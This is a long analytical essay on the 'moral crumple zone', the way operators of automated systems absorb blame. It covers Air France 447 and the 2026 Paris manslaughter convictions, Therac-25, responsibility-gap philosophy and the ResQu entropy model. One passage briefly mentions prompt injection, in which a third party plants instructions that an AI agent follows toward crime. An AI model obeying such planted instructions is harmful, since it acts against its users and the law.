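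It is hard to clear the pilot flying of all responsibility. The engines and control surfaces responded correctly throughout. Alternate law had barely changed how the nose responded to the stick, so the plane would have stayed nearly level if he had not pulled back. But the BEA concluded that the design of the stall warning, together with the way airlines train pilots, "does not generate the expected behaviour in any acceptable reliable way". If many competent pilots might have failed to recognise the stall, his failure to do so is weak evidence of a personal fault. The long climb is a better reason to blame him, though how much blame he deserves depends on how far surprise and confusion had impaired his judgment, which no recorder could measure.

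The BEA made 41 recommendations. It asked Europe's aviation regulator, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), to require regular practice in flying by hand near a stall, including at high altitude, and to put surprise into simulator training. It also wanted the agency to review how the stall warning works at very low speeds, to study a dedicated warning for the kind of fault the computers had detected, and to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack. The BEA also criticised the French authorities, whose inspections of Air France had never revealed the copilots' weakness in flying by hand. Other recommendations dealt with flight recorders and search and rescue.

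The BEA stated on the first page of its report that its investigations "are not intended to apportion blame or liability". This separation is sensible, since an engineer can fix a warning without anyone deciding who was at fault for it. Readers can still use the report's list of causes to decide whom to blame.

### The 2012 coverage and Elish's reading

Elish found that American news outlets focused on the pilots' errors when the BEA published its findings in July 2012. She cites a CNN story that reported that the autopilot had disconnected, that the pilots "did not know how to react", and that they suffered a "total loss of cognitive control". The story did not mention until its second half that Airbus knew that probes on the A330 could ice up and had begun replacing them. Air France had fitted new probes to the first of its aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off.

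CNN's reporters took the phrase about cognitive control, and the emphasis on the crew, from the BEA's own section on causes. They could also have included the criticism of warnings and training that comes soon afterwards. Elish calls the CNN story typical, but she quotes no other coverage from 2012, and one story is thin evidence for a pattern.

Learmount (2012), safety editor of the aviation publisher Flightglobal, called the upset "self-generated" and wrote of disbelief that a major airline could lose a fully serviceable aircraft. But he also noted that the pilots had been properly qualified under existing standards, and asked whether pilots at other airlines would have coped any better. He thought the industry had ignored two decades of similar accidents.

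Elish compares the blame placed on the pilots with the publicity for the Airbus A320, the first airliner with computerised flight controls of this kind. In 1986 an aviation expert promised that it would protect the people aboard from "any dumb moves by the pilot". This publicity may have misled pilots. The BEA suggests, among other possibilities, that the flying pilot shared a common belief that the plane could not stall, which would have been true under normal law.

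#### The argument from certification

Elish's most original point about the crash is that, under the framework regulators use to certify autopilots, the pilot is the only part that can have malfunctioned. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment. It is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though research on the handoff problem suggests that people handle the takeover badly. When the autopilot on flight 447 lost its data, it disconnected, as its designers intended. The failure was in the interaction between the crew and the machine, which no certificate covers.

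Her source for the time allowance, the American guidance with the three-second delay, does not fit the case because it applies to small aircraft, and the A330 is a large one that Airbus certified under European rules. The BEA supports the argument better than she does. Under the European system, a manufacturer grades each possible failure by severity, and the grade depends on what the crew can be expected to do about it. Airbus and the regulators graded the loss of speed readings "major", which is less serious than "hazardous". EASA assumed that a crew would have basic flying skills and enough training to apply the right procedure. The investigators found that nobody had a way to check whether the training was good enough, and that the assumptions about crew behaviour had not held in the crash.

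Learmount makes the same point when he says pilots are as fundamental a component of the aircraft's operation as its wings. Regulators test the aircraft's components but had largely assumed the pilots would perform as expected.

Still, the equipment could malfunction too. The probes froze, which is a mechanical failure by any ordinary standard. They had passed tests stricter than the certification rules required, but the BEA reported that most known incidents had happened outside the conditions those rules covered, and it asked EASA to change the rules. Investigators can find a part unsuitable for its job even if it meets its specification.

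The case is also a weaker example of limited control than Three Mile Island, where the operators had no direct reading of the water level. The pilots of flight 447 had a voice warning that repeated the word "stall". Elish concedes that they had enough information to react, but argues that the system had left them unable to use it. This argument is plausible, but it depends on training and the design of warnings rather than on missing information.

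### From dismissal to conviction

French law allows criminal charges against companies. According to the key dates published with the Paris Court of Appeal's ruling (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France on 29 August 2019, a chamber of the appeal court sent both companies to trial on 12 May 2021, and the trial court acquitted them on 17 April 2023.

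According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial court found some errors of "imprudence" but acquitted the companies because it found "no indisputable link of causality" between those errors and the crash. Many of the Americans who sued the makers of cockpit equipment had also lost because they could not prove causation. This is especially hard to prove when the alleged fault is a missing warning or training course, because the court must decide what a dead crew would have done if they had received it.

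Prosecutors appealed ten days later. After hearings from September to November 2025, the Cour d'appel de Paris convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum, and ordered them to pay the costs of the proceedings. Daniele Lamy, who lost her son in the crash and leads the victims' association, said outside the courtroom that justice had "absolutely been done", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

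In a separate summary, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* ("the faults found"), the court listed four faults by Airbus:

- Airbus did not provide a message that would have explained the origin of the failure to the crew within seconds, although it could have done so after the first incidents involving all three probes.
- It had not introduced a new procedure for recovering from a stall. Experts told the court that the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
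- It underestimated how serious the failure was and kept it graded as "major". A higher grade would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft, and the low one kept EASA from ordering changes to procedures and training.
- It was slow to tell airlines about the danger, which delayed their decisions on training.

It found two faults by Air France:

- The airline had not trained its crews for the situation they met on flight 447, and the training it did provide was unsuitable.
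- It took too little notice of its own crews' experience of icing in 2008 and 2009, handled their incident reports badly, and so failed to give pilots information they needed.

The court found that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. It disagreed with the trial court on whether the contribution was certain.

The defence had argued that the pilots' faults alone caused the accident and broke the chain of causation. The court entirely rejected this analysis, saying it did not stand up to an examination of the file. A similar argument had succeeded for the compass designer in the 1962 Maryland case, but there the manual had warned crews about the danger. In Paris, the fault was the lack of adequate warning and training, which helped explain why the crew reacted as they did. It would be odd if a company could escape liability by blaming mistakes that better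 information from it might have prevented.

#### How well the faults match the evidence

Many of the court's findings match those of the BEA, which had also criticised the central display, the training and the handling of earlier incidents. Other findings are more open to dispute. After the crash, EASA's test pilots simulated the blockage of multiple probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the grade of "major". This is modest evidence against the court's view, because a test pilot who expects a failure is a poor guide to how a startled crew will handle it at night.

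The court's criticism that Airbus left airlines uninformed also needs some qualification. The BEA found that Airbus, Air France and the authorities had exchanged much technical information about icing, and that Airbus had given airlines about ten presentations on unreliable speeds between 1998 and 2008. The 2008 presentation covered the startling effect of such failures and the risk of stalling at high altitude. In November 2008, however, Airbus revised its bulletin recommending newer probes and removed the statement that they performed better in icing. The following month it told EASA of 17 cases of blocked probes, nine of them from 2008, and could not explain the sudden increase.

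The court's experts and the investigators also disagreed about whether the crew could have saved the plane. The experts thought it was recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its altitude when the captain returned, but the investigators thought it was doubtless too late by then. If the investigators were right, a better procedure would have helped only if the copilots had used it in the first minute and a half.

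*Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Dawn, quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Taken literally, that phrase is hard to reconcile with the court's own summary, which describes the companies' faults as indirect contributions and denies only that the pilots' faults were the sole cause. The phrase may refer to criminal liability, since only the companies were on trial. As a moral judgment, it would overcorrect, because a pilot still made the plane climb.

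#### The appeals

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews questions of law. Airbus (2026) objected that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at the first trial. Air France pointed out that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", Claims Journal reported. Both appeals appear to be pending as of December 2026, so the convictions are not final.

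### What the ruling does to the example

On one reading, the ruling shows that the pilots of flight 447 did not shield the companies or their technology from blame. The court fined the manufacturer and the airline the maximum amount and rejected their attempt to blame the crew alone. The technology also lost its reputation for soundness. Air France had replaced the old probes on all its A330s and A340s by 11 June 2009, ten days after the crash, and EASA later banned the probes from these aircraft. By 2012 the official investigators were publicly criticising the stall warning.

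The French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, supports the opposite reading. Its *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that the accident cannot be reduced to an isolated human error. On this view, the court has confirmed that the pilots were blamed more than they deserved, and that blame protected the companies for most of 17 years. The penalty is also small, at less than €1,000 per death for each company, though Dawn expected significant damage to their reputations.

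The union's reading fits Elish's focus on press coverage, since a verdict in 2026 cannot change what people read in 2012. But blaming the pilots explains only part of the 17 years between the crash and the convictions. The flight recorders lay on the seabed for the first two years, and the 2023 acquittal rested on doubts about causation.

The ruling does more to weaken the argument from certification. Elish suggested that because the equipment had performed as certified, only the pilot was left to blame. Despite the certification, the Paris court asked whether Airbus should have graded the failure differently and told crews more about it. If the Court of Cassation upholds the convictions, a manufacturer in France will not be able to rely on certification or a pilot's mistakes to keep it out of criminal court.

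## How Elish developed the concept, 2015 to 2019

Elish took about four years to develop the argument about certification that the Paris ruling weakens, starting from a question about driverless cars. In early 2015, she and Hwang doubted that crashes of driverless cars would cause the legal crisis some writers expected, because courts had fitted autopilots and cruise control into existing law with little disruption. But they thought the courts had done this badly by leaving liability with the operator. They predicted that whoever was overseeing a driverless car would be liable for its crashes, even while companies advertised the car as driving itself.

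As a remedy, Elish and Hwang proposed making manufacturers strictly liable when a car worked as designed but not as its user expected. They reasoned that car buyers, unlike extensively trained pilots, cannot judge how risky the software is, while manufacturers have the performance data and can change the design most cheaply. Manufacturers could avoid this liability by telling users which decisions the car makes and giving them adequate means to take over.

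The working paper called the operator a "liability sponge". That summer, Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* used both that term and "moral crumple zones", and discussed several of the same cases. The essay was blunter about motives, arguing that if a court has to blame either the driver or the designers, designers have an incentive to give drivers "just enough control for a court to always rule" against them.

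Elish presented the idea at We Robot, a conference on law and robotics, on 1 April 2016, though the acknowledgements in her 2019 article give the year as 2015. The abstract published by the University of Miami School of Law lists aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare as her examples. In the 2019 article she dropped warfare, added cars, and opened with the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

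Elish also changed the definition slightly. In the Quartz essay and the conference abstract, the human may become a component that "is intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. This was close to a contradiction, because the same sentence allowed that it might happen accidentally. In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (June 2016), she wrote instead that the human "bears the brunt", and she kept this wording in 2019. The change fits her view that this can happen without anyone planning it.

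### The argument in four steps

Elish calls her concept a "provocation" and does not number her premises, but the argument of her 2019 article can be divided into four steps.

1. Control over an automated system is spread across many people and machines, and over time. An engineer who designed a display years ago and a manager who put off a repair last month both limit what the operator can do tonight.
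2. Rules and habits of blame still look for one person. Aviation law names a pilot in command, and "human error" usually means the operator's.
3. News reports and certification treat the technology as sound. Reporters repeat promises that a new machine will prevent human mistakes, and regulators count an autopilot as working if it hands over control in the way its certificate requires.
4. The operator is what remains. Designers and managers are out of sight and the machine has done what it was supposed to do, so the only fault left to find is in the person who was there.

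The first step is hard to dispute. The second and third are claims about how people behave, and either can be false in a particular accident. The third was false, for example, when the Paris court looked beyond the aircraft's certification. The fourth step follows only if the other three hold, so the argument describes a tendency.

Elish adds that designers and regulators contradict themselves by considering automation safer than people but expecting a person to be safer when something goes wrong. They have given operators the job that research on handoffs suggests people do worst.

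In 2015 Elish and Hwang offered two possible explanations for why people keep reasoning in this way. One was power, since "pilot error" is the most convenient finding for everyone except the pilot. The other was a habit of overrating machines and underrating people, which historians have documented in several periods. They said they cared more about the pattern than about its cause, and the 2019 article keeps only the second explanation. But the cause matters because the two explanations lead to different predictions. If people blame operators too much out of habit, those with nothing at stake will do it too, but if they do it because it is convenient, the excess blame should come mainly from companies and officials with something to lose.

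### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Elish builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in 1996 that societies were losing track of who should answer for harm as they handed more work to computers. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Nissenbaum held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. She called people accountable when they step forward to answer for such a harm, and she identified four barriers to this. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, explains what each barrier obscures.

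- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who caused the harm.
- Bugs: developers treat software errors as unavoidable, so nobody regards an error as a faulty action.
- Blaming the computer: people talk as if the machine were a moral agent, which hides the humans who could answer for it.
- Ownership without liability: companies sell software while denying responsibility for it, often in terms that users accept with a click. This cuts the link between blame and accountability even when it is clear who is to blame.

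Nissenbaum feared that nobody would accept responsibility. Elish writes that her concept draws attention to how operators "absorb" the responsibility when these gaps in accountability arise, rather than explaining why they arise. If she is right, the public is unlikely to notice a gap, because it already has an operator to blame.

Elish's account seems to conflict with Nissenbaum's third barrier, that people blame the computer. In Elish's main cases, people trust the computer and blame the person. Elish does not discuss this, but both can happen, and in both the designers escape notice. Whether people blame the computer or the person may depend on whether anyone could have intervened. A clerk who hands a customer a wrong bill can plausibly blame the computer, but a pilot who was holding the stick can't.

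### Therac-25, the counterexample

The Therac-25 radiation machine is Elish's example of an automated system whose operators escaped the blame. Nissenbaum had already used it to illustrate the problem of many hands. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the most thorough account. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the machine, and eleven went into use in the United States and Canada. In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave patients massive overdoses.

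The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target and then passed through a filter that weakened it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the filter, the patient received an enormous dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that later killed two patients in Texas, but there it only blew fuses.

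On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected it, saw on the screen that the beam was ready, and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also indicated that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when she pressed it. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who died five months later, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

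AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly told the clinic that the machine could not overdose a patient. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who died of the overdose on 1 May. After this second accident, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce the malfunction at will. It happened when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would.

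#### What the operators could see

Elish writes that the Therac-25 operators could not know the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong. This overstates the difference, because the Therac-25 operator in Tyler saw an error message on the days of both accidents there.

The Tyler operator had no good way to interpret the malfunction code. According to Leveson and Turner, the operator's manual did not explain the codes, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, she could tell that something was wrong with the machine but misjudged the problem because her instruments were misleading. A hostile reporter could still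 have written that a technician ignored a warning and carried on.

Elish's main explanation for why this did not happen is that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. The gap was actually about one year, from that overdose on 3 June 1985 to the *New York Times* story she cites, which had "Computer Mistake" in its headline. Her point about timing still holds, because the US Food and Drug Administration had declared the machine defective seven weeks before the story appeared.

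Leveson and Turner's account suggests two further reasons. First, AECL spent months denying that there had been any overdoses, and a company can hardly blame an operator for an accident that it says did not happen. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither a malfunction nor "any operator error" could have caused a patient's injury. Second, Hager and the operator could demonstrate the fault on demand, which plaintiffs suing over a plane crash can rarely do.

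The technicians escaped blame, but the public still did not get an accurate explanation. Leveson and Turner consider "computer error" nearly as useless an explanation as "human error". They also point to the missing hardware protections, a safety analysis that left out the software, and managers who did not follow up reports of injuries. The *Times* headline was an example of Nissenbaum's third barrier, although the lawsuits did name the manufacturer.

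### When to expect a moral crumple zone

Elish uses the contrast between Therac-25 and her main cases to identify conditions under which she expects a moral crumple zone to form. The accident is sudden and highly publicised, the press covers it before investigators have settled who was at fault, and the operator can see that something is wrong. She also suggests that a glaring product defect can protect the operator from blame, as with the Therac-25, which failed to do what its designers intended.

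An operator who sees a problem has more control than one who sees nothing, which makes blaming them plausible. If they faced a row of alarms, they look as if they should have done something, whereas a person who could not have noticed anything is obviously innocent. The moral crumple zone therefore applies to operators who know enough to seem responsible but too little to prevent the harm.

Elish's condition about early coverage fits Three Mile Island, where the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error within two weeks, but it fits flight 447 poorly. The CNN story she quotes dates from July 2012, three years after the crash, and reported the findings of a completed investigation. She could reply that the report's publication was itself a sudden news event and, for many readers, the first full explanation. But in that case, an official inquiry protects operators less reliably than the Therac-25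 comparison implies.

These conditions are best treated as hypotheses. Elish compares three cases that differ in many ways at once, so nobody can tell from them which difference mattered. A better test would compare accidents that differ in only one way, such as how soon the press reported them.

### More than a scapegoat

Elish says that a moral crumple zone is "more than just the articulation of a scapegoat" because, in her view, the systems at Three Mile Island and on flight 447 performed as designed and the accidents happened anyway. This understates the equipment failures, since a relief valve jammed at Three Mile Island and probes froze on flight 447. She argues that the design of the operators' jobs was enough to bring blame on them.

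Anyone can look for a moral crumple zone before an accident by finding a job with a duty to intervene and little means of doing so. It is much harder to predict whom a frightened manager will scapegoat. The remedies also differ. Exposing the manager may clear a scapegoat's name, but if the job is the problem, the next person to hold it will be just as vulnerable to blame.

Elish has less evidence that the design of the job by itself shifts blame onto operators. Ordinary scapegoating could explain much of the coverage of Three Mile Island, because two of the reporters' sources, the plant's management and the regulator, stood to gain from blaming the operators. A case in which nobody influential had anything to gain, and the operator still took too much of the blame, would support her claim better, but she does not offer one.

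### Early examples from driving

In 2015 Tesla proposed that a car driving itself would change lanes only after the driver approved by using the turn signal. Elish compares this to the supervised automation of aircraft and calls the driver "at once superfluous and essential". That October, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's Autosteer software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off". He also said that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and could not abdicate responsibility.

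The lane-change plan is a mild example. The car waits for approval, so the driver has time to look in the mirror and deserves some blame for approving a move into a visibly occupied lane. The danger is greater when the car acts without asking. In Slate, Elish described a May 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot was following another car along a European highway. The car in front swerved around a parked van, and the Tesla sped up and hit the van. The driver, who had done nothing, said the car "did not brake as it normally does". This is a clear example of automation complacency. Tesla responded to such crashes by saying it had warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. This response works much like Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, because the company sells the system and the customer accepts the responsibility.

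Google instead decided that it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem and stopped pursuing a car that would do all the driving except in the hardest situations. Nobody can fault the person in the car for failing to take over if the car never hands over control.

Elish thinks the blame then moved to other motorists. In 2015 Google published the record of its test cars since May 2010, which listed 12 accidents, and said that human drivers had been at fault in all of them. Ten were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the test cars may have driven more slowly or cautiously than the people behind them expected, in which case both sides contributed to the crashes. (A sentence in the 2019 article says that Google's cars had caused all but one of the accidents, which looks like a slip, since it goes on to say that human drivers were at fault.)

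The rear-end collisions are her weakest example. She concedes that they may be the most common kind of collision on the stop-and-go streets of Palo Alto, and she has no figures for ordinary cars there. A driver who hits the car in front could usually have left more room, so it is hard to show that these motorists had little control. They were also not operating the automated system, and including them stretches the concept to cover almost anyone near a machine. The example supports her third step, since the company announced who was at fault in its own accidents and the press repeated it.

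### Objections to the method

Elish chose her two main accidents because she thought the operators had taken the blame, so these accidents cannot show how often this happens. To measure that, a researcher would have to collect accidents by a neutral rule, such as every major crash in which an autopilot disconnected, and count how many operators were blamed for more than they controlled. Elish could reply that she set out to draw attention to a dynamic and subtitled the article "Cautionary Tales". One good case is enough to show that something can happen. But she also asks whether self-driving cars will create moral crumple zones and answers "Probably", and that forecast requires some idea of how often they occur.

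Elish's press evidence is thin and almost entirely American, even for the crash of a French airliner. She acknowledges that she is writing mainly about the American context, which explains her choice of sources but does not show that American coverage was uniform. In Slate, she credits a 2014 *Vanity Fair* essay with drawing public attention to the role of automation in the flight 447 crash. American readers could therefore find a fuller explanation in a popular magazine within about two years of the CNN story.

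Elish acknowledges that the official reports on both accidents also named wider causes. She claims that the simpler story persisted in public even as experts gave more complex accounts, and for Three Mile Island she cites a 1999 documentary as evidence. Because her subject is public perception and not legal liability, a careful report that few people read does not refute her claim.

That reply shifts the argument from court cases, which have definite outcomes and on which the 2015 working paper largely rested, to public perception, which is harder to measure and has less certain effects. Elish says only that perceptions "may permeate" the formal ways of holding people accountable. She also says that people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights, an effect that does not depend on judges. Misplaced blame could plausibly do harm this way without leaving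 a trace in court records, but she gives no example.

#### Misattribution compared with what?

The most serious difficulty is that "misattribution" implies a correct attribution, and Elish does not say how to determine it. She seems to assume that responsibility should be proportional to control. She complains that control in aviation has been distributed but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly". The Quartz essay likewise says that, traditionally, the more control people have over something, the more responsible they are for it.

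Blame has to depend on how a person behaved as well as how much control they had, as the example of Ruth's behavior that night at the waterworks showed. An operator is no less negligent when investigators discover that a manager was negligent too, because blame isn't a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves.

Other writers supply parts of a standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it makes no sense to blame someone who could not have avoided an accident by acting differently. This clears operators who were helpless, but most of Elish's operators could have done something. Feinberg's test, which Nissenbaum used, also requires that the action was faulty. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add a presumption from safety science that the people running a system were generally acting in good faith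 and making the best judgments they could with the information they had. Whoever blames the operator would then have the burden of proof, but the presumption was meant for understanding accidents, and a court may need something stricter.

Elish can avoid part of the problem, because some errors of blame are visible without a complete theory. If investigators find that designers, managers and operators all contributed to an accident, but the headlines mention only the operators, then the designers and managers received too little blame. Whether the operators received too much depends on what they knew and what they could reasonably have done.

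## How much responsibility the operator bears, in philosophy and in a quantitative model

About a decade before Elish wrote about operators who take too much blame, philosophers had begun to worry that automated systems would leave nobody to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is about machines that learn, such as neural networks. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. This is fair as long as they can predict its behaviour, but a learning machine may do things that neither could have predicted, even in principle. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with a "responsibility gap".

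Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who could be held responsible for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot control the choices of a machine that learns from experience. The commanding officer took a risk by sending it, as officers do when they fire artillery, but the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less the officer controls whom it kills. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and therefore concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

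The inference from "unpredictable" to "blameless" is too quick in both arguments. A company that sells a learning machine may be unable to predict any particular mistake, but it can still know that mistakes will happen and limit what the machine can do. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery but rejects it for autonomous weapons because they choose their targets. He concedes that the sense in which they could choose differently remains "somewhat mysterious".

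*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Neither the developer nor the user can predict what an agent will do, and the agent is not a legal person, so it might commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. One listed cause is prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions for the agent to follow, though that third party is then an obvious suspect.

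### Nobody responsible, or the wrong person blamed

Matthias and Sparrow write about who deserves to be held responsible for a harm, while Elish writes about whom people blame in practice, so both claims could be true of the same accident. Even if nobody deserves the blame for a disaster, the public may still demand a culprit, and the operator is the nearest person to blame. Sparrow anticipated this when he warned that the armed forces, which preferred to hold the commanding officer responsible, might punish officers for things they could not control.

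Elish's own main cases, however, did not involve a responsibility gap. The equipment at Three Mile Island and on flight 447 did not learn, and investigators found failings by designers, managers and regulators. Clearing the operator ends the search for a culprit when there is a responsibility gap, but in a moral crumple zone it should prompt a search for others at fault.

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes people who doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps, people who accept the gaps without much concern, and people who consider them a serious problem. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, belongs to the first group. He disagrees with both pessimists who want to halt the use of AI systems and optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume that technology has created one.

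Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss this as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what he did, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. Kiener generalises that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, whether or not they were at fault. The engineers, testers, regulators and users who contribute to a driverless car's crash can all meet this condition, so Kiener finds many people responsible, contrary to the view that such crashes leave a responsibility gap.

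Kiener explicitly uses "responsible" to mean answerable rather than blameworthy. Ruth, the night worker at the waterworks, can answer to the people who fell ill by explaining what she saw and when, but it does not follow that she deserves a conviction. Kiener's argument would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone the army could justly punish, because many people can owe explanations without any of them being to blame.

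In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. This has some appeal for anyone worried about operators, because blaming nobody for an accident is better than blaming an innocent person. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) object to leaving these gaps alone. They want to clarify who is responsible so that people are not blamed unfairly and engineers can learn from mistakes. Their policy is safer, because companies have an interest in their accidents being judged nobody's fault.

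### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and officials debating autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control" over them. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one of its designers or users who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) applies both conditions to drone swarms in disaster response.

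The machine at Ruth's waterworks fails the tracking condition when its sensor sticks. The people who installed it wanted safe water, but from three o'clock the dose depends on a false reading instead of the water's actual chlorine level. Ruth could correct this by stopping the machine, but so could a second sensor wired to a cut-off valve, so the tracking condition does not require a person in the control room.

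Tracing is harder. Ruth knows that it is her job to stop the machine, but if nobody told her that the alarm relies on the same sensor, she will take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The engineer who wired the alarm is a better candidate if he realised how much the night shift depended on it. If he did not, and the manager who refused to pay for a spare sensor never learned about the wiring, no single person understood the system and the tracing condition fails too. That would be a kind of responsibility gap, though the three of them could have closed it in a single meeting.

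Longo warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt a system or disagree with it. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, putting Ruth in the control room provides little more than the appearance of human control unless she also gets the knowledge and instruments to do the job.

### Task, causal part, culpability and liability

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a more useful set of tests for judging one person, with separate criteria for each of the familiar senses of "responsible".

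| What to ask about | Porter and colleagues' test | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Is it clear, suited to the setting, achievable with the support she has, and compatible with her other duties? | Clear, but barely achievable over an eight-hour shift with that alarm |
| Causal part | Was her conduct a necessary element in a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm? | Yes, for the people whom an earlier look would have spared |
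| Culpability | Could she have acted otherwise and foreseen the harm, and did she fall short of a moral duty or standard of care? | Depends mostly on whether she was doing her rounds |
| Liability | For most crimes, did she commit the prohibited act in the required state of mind? For negligence, did she breach a legal duty of care and so cause harm of the kind it covers? | Depends on the charge and the local law |

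The tests for the task are the most useful addition because anyone can apply them before an accident. Porter and colleagues give the example of expecting a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly, which is unrealistic however diligent the person is. If nobody could have carried out the operator's task, an inquiry can ask who assigned it and why.

Ryan and colleagues point out that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as when an employer has to pay for a worker's lapse. Porter and colleagues' account of liability needs correcting on this point, because it treats causing the harm as necessary for being liable. They also suggest that operators become "liability sinks", people who absorb legal liability for a system's failures, because the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. This is plausible for an insured doctor but less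 so for a night worker with no money, who has more reason to fear dismissal or a criminal charge than a lawsuit.

### The ResQu model

None of these tests produces a number. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to calculate one for the operator's causal responsibility. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines it as the share of uncertainty about the system's final action that remains after accounting for everything the automation did, and attributes that share to the human.

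They measure uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory whose unit is the bit. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The general formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

- Z is the action that the whole system finally carries out.
- Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements of m features of its surroundings.
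- Yₐ is its analysis, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible states of the world.
- Yₛ is the action it selects.
- H(Z) is the entropy of Z for someone who knows only how often the system takes each action.
- The upright bar means "given", so the top line is the entropy of Z that remains for someone who also knows all the Y values.

In the simplest arrangement an alarm gives one of two verdicts and the operator decides what to do. Writing X for the operator's action and Y for the alarm's verdict, the formula becomes:

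Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X | Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x | y) log₂ p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the probability that the operator takes action x, p(y) is the probability that the alarm gives verdict y, and p(x | y) is the probability of action x when the verdict is y. Σ means the sum over all possible actions or verdicts, and log₂ is the base-2 logarithm. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

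If an operator always follows the alarm, the alarm's verdict determines the operator's action. H(X | Y), the uncertainty about the action once the verdict is known, is therefore zero, and so is the operator's responsibility in the model.

Now suppose that the alarm says "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and that the operator departs from it in 10% of cases of each kind. The operator still says "yes" half the time overall, so H(X) is one bit. Given either verdict, there is a 0.9 probability that the operator agrees and a 0.1 probability that they do not:

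H(X | Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits

Dividing by one bit gives a responsibility of about 0.47. Rare departures add a great deal of uncertainty, so the figure is higher than one might expect for someone who agrees with the alarm nine times out of ten.

#### What the number leaves out

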